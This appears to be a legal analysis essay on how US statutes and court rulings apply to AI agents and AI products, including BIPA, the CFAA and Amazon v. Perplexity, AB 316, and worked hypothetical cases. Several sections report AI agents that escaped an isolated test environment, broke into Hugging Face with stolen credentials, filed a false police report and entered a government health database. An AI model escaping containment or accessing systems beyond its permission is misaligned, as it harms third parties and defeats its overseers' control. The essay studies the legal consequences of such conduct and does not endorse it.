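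Federal trial judges in Illinois now have to apply the cap to pending cases. The Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree, because the statute is a state law. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that experts still expected the ruling to lower settlements. Jackson Lewis adds that courts may have to reconsider whether some BIPA suits belong in federal court. Federal courts generally hear state-law claims only if more than $75,000 is at stake for one person, or more than $5 million for a class. A worker with 500 scans could easily claim more than $75,000 before the amendment, but a worker limited to one recovery cannot.

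### Classes and settlements

Even with the cap, total damages can be enormous when the class is large. In August, Young (2026) reported in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* that the Seventh Circuit had rejected Apple's appeal against certification of a BIPA class over face scans of iPhone photos. The $32.5 billion in the title equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

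Other class rulings have helped defendants. In *Timothee* the judge struck the proposed nationwide class because many visitors to the food bank sites would not have sent the information at issue. Under *TransUnion*, a federal court can award damages only to class members who have standing. That could divide a class of callers if some gave a credit card number and others only asked about opening hours, although *Lisota* suggests that the content of a call need not matter.

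Clearview AI settled because it could not afford the damages. Under the terms described in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), a Seventh Circuit opinion by Judge David Hamilton, the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in the company if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or, by the end of September 2027, demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the trial court approved the deal. The class estimated Clearview's value in January 2024 at $225 million, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million. Each Illinois member would get ten shares of the money, each member from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and every other member would get one.

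The two people who appealed objected that victims would profit from the growth of the business that had invaded their privacy. Hamilton thought the objection had little force without a stronger legal claim, and he found nothing inherently wrong with paying the class in equity or with placing no new limits on Clearview's business. The retired judge who mediated had said that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions, so winning at trial might have brought the class almost nothing. But the court vacated the settlement because nobody had separately represented the people who would get one share. None of the eight original class representatives had accepted the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them all, which Hamilton called a potential "red flag".

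Hamilton compared the stake with earlier BIPA settlements of $650 million from Facebook, $100 million from Google, $92 million from TikTok and $35 million from Snap. These sums are poor evidence of how strong the claims were, because they also depend on the size of the class and what the defendant could pay.

### Why the published rulings mislead

Companies often settle soon after losing a motion to dismiss, when their costs are about to rise. CVS settled with Baker about five months after Judge Saris ruled against it, and ConverseNow agreed to settle about ten months after Judge Illston's ruling. In both cases, when the judge last ruled on whether the claim could go ahead, she assumed the plaintiff's allegations were true. Anyone who counts such rulings will therefore overestimate how often these statutes cover AI systems.

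Rulings on evidence are biased the other way, making the plaintiffs' theories look weaker than they would if every case were decided on the evidence. A company that pays to reach summary judgment usually expects to win, and the defendants in *Torres*, *Gutierrez* and *Zellmer* did. A vendor whose engineers had written that they mined customers' calls would have good reason to settle before a judge read it. There are exceptions, since Meta took the Flo case to a jury and lost.

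Because of standing requirements, suits about trivial information also tend to leave federal court before a judge interprets the statute. Federal judges are therefore more likely to interpret it in cases like Taylor's, which involved a credit card number, and such facts probably make a broad reading more attractive.

Some disputes never produce a ruling. ZwillGen writes that hundreds or thousands of companies have received pen register suits or demand letters, and a company that pays after a demand letter leaves no court record.

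## Who answers for what an AI agent does

In the cases so far, judges have mostly had to decide what a system is, such as whether interview software is a lie detector. An AI agent is software that browses the web, buys things or makes phone calls with little human direction, so it can do things that nobody specifically told it to do. A judge may then have to decide whether anyone permitted the act, whose act it was, and whether anyone intended it.

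### Permission to enter a computer

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. Congress never defined "authorization", so it is unclear from the statute whether access is authorized when an account holder allows it but the website's owner objects.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was entitled to use. Six justices held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who use their access for an improper purpose. Justice Barrett compared the question to whether a gate is up or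 down. In a footnote, she left open whether a contract or policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) had already brought the question of objecting websites before the Ninth Circuit. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered its users' social media contacts in one place and, with their permission, sent messages through their Facebook accounts. Facebook told Power to stop and tried to block it, but Power carried on. The court held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the act, but that Power violated it by continuing after Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission. The court compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box. If he brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank bans him, the friend's key does not entitle him to go back in.

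### Amazon and the shopping assistant

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Judge Milan Smith described how it works in the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026):

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
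3. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The browser, running on the user's own computer, carries them out. Only the browser communicates with Amazon.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself to websites, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), and asked for a preliminary injunction.

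Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court for northern California granted the injunction on March 9, 2026, after calling the question close. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that she found Amazon had not authorized the access, regardless of what the user had permitted. This was a straightforward application of *Power Ventures*, which no court had previously applied to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Stays kept the injunction on hold while Perplexity appealed.

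On August 4, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. They thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all, so they did not decide whether any access was authorized. In their view, the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Van Buren* had described access as entering a system, and Perplexity's own machines never entered Amazon's.

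The judges also invoked the rule of lenity because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law. If Perplexity were breaking in, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to expose them to prosecution for shopping this way.

Perplexity likened the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address and card number at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". The comparison with Safari understates what the Assistant does, because Safari does not choose where to click next. If the Assistant is instead the equivalent of a personal shopper, it resembles the borrower of the safe deposit key, whom the bank may turn away.

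Judge Smith found neither side's precedents a perfect match. He noted that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook. He is right, but that assumption helped decide the case, and Power's users had also clicked to approve the messages. The statement that the Assistant is not a person settles little, because Amazon was suing Perplexity, and "whoever" includes companies. The court's view of who was using the tool decided Amazon's case. The user chose the goal and Perplexity's servers determined the steps, and the judges gave more weight to the goal.

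The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the ruling as technically correct. Judge Smith quoted the brief at length, including its point that "Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's servers". Engineering therefore matters far more here than in *Aereo*, where the Supreme Court dismissed the company's thousands of tiny antennas as behind-the-scenes detail. Some AI agents run a browser on the vendor's computers instead of the user's. A shopper might see no difference, but the vendor's machines would then communicate directly with the store, as Power's did with Facebook.

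The result under the California law is harder to defend. The CDAFA also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes" a computer "to be accessed". A company whose servers tell a browser what to do next on Amazon's site arguably causes the access, even if the user does the accessing. The judges acknowledged that the state law might define access more broadly, but said that it still focused on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. They did not explain why only one person could fit that description.

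Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision is about a preliminary injunction, so Amazon can still try to prove in the district court that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to be the one entering. The judges expressly left that possibility open, along with tort claims.

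### When the user agrees and the website objects

For now, a user's permission is therefore enough to protect the maker of an assistant that works inside the user's own browser. Permission matters because it helps to make the user the one who accesses the website, and the user has her own right to do so. This protection does not depend on the user being able to overrule the website. Judge Chesney's view that a user cannot do that is still consistent with *Power Ventures*, which the appeals court distinguished but did not overturn.

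The website can still act against the user. Judge Smith noted that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service. It could forbid AI assistants, close the accounts of customers who use them, or sue for breach of contract. A customer who opened a new account after such a ban and sent her assistant back in would be in a position like Power's. Few stores will want to sue customers, so in practice the ruling moves the dispute to technical measures. It then matters whether an agent has to identify itself, and the CFAA has no rule on that.

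The outcome seems right for shopping. A screen reader also acts between a blind customer and a website, and it would be odd if the store could make the screen reader's developer a criminal by sending a letter. The same reasoning is harder to accept if an agent causes harm that its user did not ask for, such as overloading a site with requests, because treating the user as the only person who acted would leave the company that designed the behavior out of the case.

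Meeting notetakers fit the computer-access laws less well than shopping agents do. Judge Lee's dismissal of the computer-access claims against Otter is unsurprising, because a notetaker that joins an online meeting receives what the platform sends to everyone present, and it is hard to say whose computer the notetaker has entered. The CDAFA also allows private suits only by the owner or lessee of a computer or data who has suffered damage or loss. A person who objects to a recording has usually lost privacy, which the wiretapping laws are better designed to protect.

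### Contracts made by software

If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user may want to deny having bought it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model state law that the Uniform Law Commission completed in 1999, has a rule for this. Every state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates an action, or responds to electronic records, without review by an individual. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they had agreed to.

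An electronic agent is not a legal agent. The act's drafters treated it as a tool and explained in their official comments that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for what it does. They also anticipated that software might become able to act autonomously, not just automatically, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. The act is an exception among the laws in these disputes because its drafters had AI in mind.

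UETA gives less guidance on whether a particular purchase was the user's. Its attribution rule attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and lets the other party prove this in any manner. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly upholds contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Suppose a woman tells an agent to buy a printer for under $200 and it buys one for $900. The seller can argue that she chose the tool and gave it her card, while she can argue that she never authorized that price. UETA lets a person undo some mistakes she makes in dealing with another party's software, but it has no matching rule for mistakes her own software makes.

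If an AI agent makes a mistaken purchase and the seller had no reason to suspect an error, a judge would probably hold the user to it, because she was better placed than the seller to set a limit. The reasoning is the same as in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where whoever directs the tool is responsible for the result. The user's right to send an agent shopping comes with the risk that it shops badly, although she may have a claim against the agent's vendor if its terms allow one.

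### Artificial voices and the agency that interprets the law

An agent that makes phone calls can violate the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, which restricts calls that use artificial voices. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. On February 8, the Federal Communications Commission ruled unanimously that voices generated by current AI technology are artificial under the TCPA. A caller therefore generally needs the recipient's prior consent, which must be in writing for most marketing calls. A recipient can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller acted willfully or knowingly.

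Under functional equivalence, an AI voice that converses as well as a person could count as a live caller, and callers who used one would escape the restrictions on artificial voices. The FCC refused to exempt technology claimed to be the equivalent of a live agent. Its reading is better because Congress restricted voices based on how they are made, regardless of how convincing they sound.

Until recently, many courts would have treated the ruling as binding. That changed on June 20, 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about junk faxes. The FCC had decided that a service delivering faxes online is not a "telephone facsimile machine", and the lower courts thought they had to follow that decision. Six justices held that a district court must interpret the statute for itself, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

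The FCC's ruling on AI voices is now persuasive rather than binding, but that is unlikely to help callers much. The FCC relied on the ordinary meaning of "artificial", and *Duguid* does not count against that reading because it interpreted only the definition of an autodialer. A defendant could argue that Congress had in mind recorded messages that could not answer questions. This is somewhat plausible as history, but Congress listed artificial voices separately from prerecorded ones and made no exception for voices that can converse.

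*McLaughlin* may matter more for attribution. The act applies to a person who "makes" a call, and judges now also have to decide for themselves who that includes. The FCC has said it can include someone so involved in placing a particular call that the law should treat them as having initiated it. Whether an AI agent's vendor meets that description depends on who chose the number, the time and the message.

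### The defense that the AI did it

A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares, and he brought a small claim before a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In 2024 the tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered Air Canada to pay.

California has since barred this argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame another person. AB 316 creates no new liability, and the plaintiff must still prove every element of a claim. Its main effect may be to keep juries from hearing that an unpredictable machine broke the causal chain between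 a company's conduct and the injury.

AB 316 would not have barred Perplexity's defense, because Perplexity made the opposite argument. It said that the Assistant had no intent apart from what the user directed, and the law still allows a defendant to blame the user rather than the machine.

The first prominent case to rely on AB 316 concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, the company's AI agents escaped a test environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had directed them to do so. OpenAI has said it learned of the intrusion days later from Hugging Face.

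The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST accuses OpenAI of violating the CDAFA by accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing others to access them, and of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant". It also accuses OpenAI of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

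Access is easier for LASST to prove than it was for Amazon. No customer had sent these agents anywhere, so a judge could not attribute the break-in to a user. OpenAI built the agents and ran them on its own systems. It is harder to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", because AB 316 removes a defense but does not establish knowledge.

LASST may also be the wrong plaintiff, so a judge could agree with its theory and still dismiss its suit. The CDAFA lets only the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue, which here means Hugging Face or its users. AB 316 has a similar limit, because it applies to AI that allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff".

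### Whose intent counts

Most of the older statutes make something depend on the defendant's state of mind:

| Law | State of mind |
|---|---|
| CFAA | Intentional access |
| CDAFA | Knowing access |
| Wiretap Act | Intentional interception |
| CIPA sections 631 and 632 | Intentional tapping or willful reading; intentional recording |
| FCRA | Negligence for actual losses, willfulness for fixed sums |
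| BIPA | Negligence for $1,000, recklessness or intent for $5,000 |
| TCPA | None for $500, willful or knowing conduct for up to $1,500 |
| Title VII | Intent for disparate treatment, none for disparate impact |

Judges have looked for this state of mind in the company, not the software. Judge Illston relied on how ConverseNow had tailored its system to Domino's, and Judge Donato relied on what Meta knew about the data it was getting from Flo. In both cases the software did what its maker had built it to do. The inference that the company had the required state of mind is weaker if an agent does something its maker tried to prevent.

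In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that willful violations of the FCRA include reckless ones, but that a company is not reckless if it followed a reasonable, though mistaken, reading of the act. This could help vendors of hiring software. Even if a judge decides that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, the company could argue that no court had ruled on the question before, and so avoid the fixed sums owed for willful violations, which make the class action valuable.

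In a Singapore case, software made the decision to trade. In April 2017 a cryptocurrency exchange, Quoine, suffered a technical failure, and a trading program owned by the firm B2C2 sold on the exchange at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that B2C2 must have known of the mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court examined what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades, and found that he had not foreseen or tried to exploit such an error.

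That approach worked because the program was deterministic, always producing the same trade from the same inputs, and its programmer had chosen the prices. Nobody writes down what an agent built on a language model will do in each situation. A court can still examine what the developers knew about the agent's tendencies, but knowing that an agent sometimes breaks rules is different from intending a particular break-in.

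Companies that replace people with software can gain an advantage when liability depends on intent. An employer ordinarily answers for wrongs its employees commit on the job, including many intentional ones, so an employee's intent can make the employer liable. If an AI agent does the same job and commits the same wrong, there may be no intent to attribute to the company. Judge Lin's treatment of Workday as its customers' legal agent does not solve this problem, because a company's intent also comes from its people.

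In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should stop looking for intentions that AI systems lack and hold them to objective standards, which are based on conduct and risk rather than state of mind. Since software cannot pay damages, the people who design, deploy and use it would have to meet those standards. In some areas, the law already presumes that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions, and in others it imposes a duty of reasonable care or strict liability.

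Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, a rule that keeps people from being afraid to speak. A program has no such fear, so they would treat a false statement by a chatbot more like an injury from a defective product.

The proposal would work well where judges make the rules, as in negligence, but it is much harder to apply to statutes. Congress wrote "intentionally" into the CFAA and the Wiretap Act, and a judge who replaced it with a reasonable-care standard would be rewriting a criminal law, which the Supreme Court refused to do for airplanes in *McBoyle*. The rule of lenity would also weigh against that change. A judge could partly achieve the same result by treating a company as intending what it knew its agents were practically certain to do, which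 is an established meaning of intent.

Another objection is that the premise may be going out of date. Ayres and Balkin limited it to the AI systems of their day, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated with one another for more than two days. One could argue that an agent that plans and pursues a goal has the functional equivalent of an intention. Even if a judge agreed, that might not help a victim, because the judge would still need a rule for attributing the agent's goal to a company. The proposal avoids this problem by making the company answer for the risk whether or not the agent had intentions.

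An objective standard also requires a definition of reasonable care, and no settled practice defines it for testing an agent that can find unknown flaws in other people's computers. A company that did what its competitors did might escape liability even if the whole industry's practice was dangerous. Strict liability would avoid that problem, but it would make a careful developer pay as much as a careless one.

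### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. On its first page, his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites a law that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, traditionally something like a polluting factory that endangers a whole community. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to.

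Neither law requires the state to show that OpenAI meant to attack anyone. Bonta's lawyers rely on foreseeability instead. They call the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. They allege that:

- OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, although it includes them in the versions it releases.
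- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
- It had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that it tested its models securely.
- It has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The last of these is the most damaging if it is accurate, but its value as evidence depends on when the incidents happened. Incidents before July would show what OpenAI should have expected, while later ones would mainly show that the danger continues, which matters to the request for a court order.

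OpenAI could answer that nobody foresaw this particular attack. Boone reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. But in negligence law, a defendant generally needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, and a similar approach here would favor the state. AB 316 does not stop OpenAI from presenting evidence on foreseeability, so the two sides are likely to dispute it.

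If OpenAI's published research on the dangers of its models becomes the best evidence against it, other companies have a reason to publish less. The state can reply that it also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and that a company can avoid that charge by disclosing the dangers it finds and acting on them.

Precedents for this kind of nuisance claim are mixed. In 2017 the California Court of Appeal upheld much of a judgment against former makers of lead paint, because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, refusing to extend nuisance law to the marketing of a legal product. California's precedent is the relevant one, which is why the state stresses what OpenAI knew. OpenAI can point out that it was not selling these experimental models, but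 that may hurt its defense, because a dangerous activity on a company's own premises that affects people outside is closer to an ordinary nuisance than selling a product is.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Boone that the suit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Wells's *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying at his press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." The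 case is new, and OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations in court.

### The suit to stop frontier development

Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the same court, asking for much more under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the development of artificial general intelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

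Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, including an agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and one that got into an Australian government health database. But most of the opening consists of the companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI will go very badly, and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

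Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs suing under this law have had to show since 2004 that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, so the nonprofits could plausibly meet it.

The merits are harder for the nonprofits. A practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law only if it violates some other law, and no statute forbids building more capable AI. The nonprofits can tie particular incidents to the computer-access laws, but that would support an order to contain agents better, not one to stop developing models. The ban on "unfair" practices is broader, but the California Supreme Court warned in 1999, in a case between competing telephone companies, that judges may not simply enforce their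 own ideas of fairness. The companies can add that in 2025 California required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which suggests that legislators chose to regulate this work rather than ban it.

The executives' statements are better evidence of risk than of illegality. They could matter under one California test for unfairness, in which a judge weighs the harm of a practice against its usefulness. But a trial judge would then have to decide whether the world is better off without the next generation of AI models, a question courts usually leave to legislators. As of the day after the nonprofits sued, no court had ruled on the suit and no defendant had filed a response.

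## Predictions for AI agents, tested on worked cases

Most of the harm that AI agents do will be more ordinary than the Hugging Face attack, such as a secretly recorded phone call or an unwanted purchase. The legislators who wrote the older statutes did not anticipate AI agents running errands, but rulings so far allow some predictions. For each statutory term, the table gives what a plaintiff must show and how far the test has survived in court.

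| Term | What the plaintiff must show | Leading ruling | Stage | Beyond a motion to dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector test (Massachusetts) | The employer used the tool to judge honesty | *Saint Cyr v. JPMorgan Chase* (2025), for the bank | Motion to dismiss, on appeal | Untested; CVS settled with Baker |
| Third party to a conversation (CIPA, section 631) | The vendor can use the call for itself or, under the extension test, does so | *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), for the caller | Motion to dismiss | Untested for AI call tools; ConverseNow agreed to settle |
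| Reading in transit (section 631) | The vendor tried to understand the words before they arrived | *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), for the clinics | Summary judgment | Defendants have won, but over website software |
| Recording device (section 632) | A device recorded a confidential conversation without everyone's consent | *Frasco v. Flo Health* (2025), for the users | Jury verdict | Survived; Meta planned to appeal |
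| Pen register (CIPA) | The software records where a message is going | *Variety Media v. Superior Court* (2026), for the website | Tentative appellate ruling on a complaint | Untested; SB 690 ends most private suits |
| Biometric identifier (BIPA) | Data from the plaintiff's body could identify them | *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), for Meta | Summary judgment, upheld on appeal | Mixed; *Delgado v. Meta* survived summary judgment |
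| Consumer reporting agency (FCRA) | The vendor evaluates people in order to supply reports | *Kistler v. Eightfold*, undecided | Motion to dismiss pending | Untested |
| Employer's agent (Title VII and others) | The employer delegated a hiring function to the vendor | *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), for the applicant | Motion to dismiss | Preliminary collective in 2025; evidence not yet weighed |
| Unauthorized access (CFAA) | The defendant itself entered the computer without permission | *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), for Perplexity | Appeal from a preliminary injunction | Amazon can still offer evidence of control |
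| Artificial voice (TCPA) | Technology made the voice, and the recipient had not consented | Federal Communications Commission (2024) | Agency ruling | Courts need not follow it |

Plaintiffs got past summary judgment only under the recording and biometric laws. Meta was the defendant in both cases, and it can afford to keep litigating when a smaller company would settle.

### One agent, three errands

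Suppose Nadia runs a design firm in Oakland with thirty employees, some in Boston. She subscribes to a personal AI agent, which its vendor runs on a model that another company developed. In one week she asks it to phone a landlord about an apartment, interview twelve applicants for a job in Boston, and order a battery for her electric bicycle.

Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below are rough estimates of the chance that a claim would survive a motion to dismiss if judges followed the rulings in the table. The chance of winning on the evidence is lower.

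### The call to the landlord

The agent calls the landlord's cell phone in an artificial voice, asks about rent and pets, and saves a word-for-word transcript on the vendor's servers without telling him. His strongest claim is under section 632.7 of CIPA, because it protects cell phone calls even if nobody mentions anything confidential. In *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021), the California Supreme Court held that this section applies to the people on a call as well as to outsiders, so he does not need to prove that the vendor was a third party. He could sue Nadia too, but a lawyer would prefer to sue the vendor, because its agents make similar calls for thousands of users and it could owe $5,000 for each call.

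The vendor's best defense is that it saved no sound and that a transcript is only notes, which anyone may take during a call. This works for a three-line summary, but a complete transcript serves most of the purposes of a recording because it preserves exactly what the landlord said. The claim has about a 70 percent chance of succeeding if the agent kept a complete transcript and 35 percent if it kept only a summary.

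If the vendor trains its software on the transcripts, the landlord can add a claim under section 631. He presumably thought his words were going to a prospective tenant, much as Taylor thought she was talking to Domino's. The model developer faces this claim only if it receives the words during the call and can use them for itself.

The vendor could avoid most of this risk by having the agent start each call by disclosing that it is an AI system and that a named company is keeping a transcript. A landlord who keeps talking after that has probably consented.

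He might also sue for $500 under the TCPA because the voice was artificial. That claim is weak if he advertised the number for rental inquiries, since the Federal Communications Commission has long treated giving out a number as permission to call it. The claim is stronger if the agent found a private number by searching the web. The vendor's software would then have chosen both the number and when to call it, so the vendor would be more likely than Nadia to count as the caller.

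### The interviews

Nadia tells the agent to interview the applicants by video and choose "the three most capable and honest". Because the job is in Massachusetts, an applicant can sue her firm under section 19B, and the instruction is direct evidence of the firm's purpose. The firm would answer that it wanted a general impression of the applicants and that honesty was a small part of it. An applicant who can quote the instruction has about a 75 percent chance, while one who can't is in Saint Cyr's position and has perhaps a 20 percent chance.

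HireVue's recorded questions gave applicants no way to find out what the employer was scoring. But an applicant can ask a conversational agent what it is looking for, and the agent may repeat its instructions. The reply could be wrong, because language models sometimes describe their own instructions inaccurately, but it might still be enough for a complaint, which needs only plausible allegations.

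If Nadia had asked only for the best three, the applicants would have to turn to discrimination law. Suppose six are men and six are women, and the agent picks two men and one woman. A random draw would also favor men half the time, so this result proves nothing about her firm. But if a thousand firms used the same agent with the same result, it would have picked 2,000 of 6,000 men and 1,000 of 6,000 women. The women's selection rate would be half the men's, well below the four-fifths ratio that a 1978 federal guideline used as a warning sign. Only the vendor is likely to have records from all thousand firms, so it is the likelier defendant, as in *Mobley*.

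The vendor has a better defense than Workday had because it sold a general assistant, not hiring software. It can argue that it never agreed to recruit for anyone, and a legal agent ordinarily has to accept the role. The claim has about a 45 percent chance of succeeding.

An FCRA claim is possible if the agent also searched the web for information about each applicant, because the vendor would then have evaluated outside information and sent the result to an employer. But the act covers only companies that do this regularly and for the purpose of supplying reports, and a vendor whose product mostly books travel and answers email can plausibly deny having that purpose. The claim has about a 30 percent chance of succeeding.

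### The shop that bans bots

The battery shop's terms forbid bots, but the agent logs in with Nadia's password. If the agent works through the browser on her laptop, under *Amazon v. Perplexity* she is the one who accessed the site. A CFAA claim against the agent's vendor would have perhaps a 15 percent chance of success in the Ninth Circuit.

If the browser runs on the vendor's computers and the shop has written to the vendor to withdraw permission, the shop's case looks more like *Power Ventures*, and its chance rises to about 55 percent. The vendor would still argue that Nadia's request and password made the visit hers.

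The shop's clearest claim is against Nadia for breaking its terms, but it is hardly worth bringing because her visit cost the shop nothing. Companies with more at stake have brought other claims as well. ZwillGen describes how Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 over the copying of its users' posts, with claims including breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property. In a 2003 case about unwanted email, the California Supreme Court held that this kind of trespass requires some harm to the computer system or its operation. One shopping agent rarely causes such harm, although a million of them might.

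### The wrong battery

Nadia's agent buys a $640 battery in a final sale, and it does not fit the bicycle. If Nadia refuses to pay, the shop has about an 80 percent chance of winning, because she gave the agent her password and card and the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Her bank probably won't refund her either. Federal rules protect debit card holders from unauthorized payments, but not from payments by someone they gave the card to, unless they have told the bank that the person is no longer authorized. She would not get a refund if a judge compared the agent to that person, and if the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under the CFAA, she made the payment herself.

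She could also sue the vendor, but courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, a limit known as the economic loss rule. The vendor's terms of service probably limit what it would owe her on a contract claim. Her strongest claim is for deceptive advertising, which has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding if the vendor promised that the agent checks compatibility before buying and 15 percent if it did not. The terms may also require private arbitration, in which case no court would rule on the dispute.

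### How these predictions could prove wrong

Plaintiffs will probably do better against vendors that reuse the conversations their agents capture. In California, the claims in *Tate*, *Taylor*, *Valencia* and *Otter* alleged reuse and survived, while those in *Graham* and *Cody* did not allege it specifically and failed.

*Lisota* is the main evidence against this prediction, because the judge treated training on calls as part of RingCentral's service. But she was applying a federal exception for communication providers, and the vendor of a personal agent might not qualify as one. The prediction would fail if California judges adopted her view of training, or if they treated a vendor that had promised not to reuse calls the same as one that reuses them. It could also become impossible to test if vendors stop reusing calls for fear of these suits.

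Where the browser runs will probably decide more computer-access cases than what the agent does on the site. This prediction would be wrong if a court ruled that a user's request also covers a browser on the vendor's servers, or if the district court found that Perplexity controlled its Assistant closely enough to be the one entering Amazon's computers.

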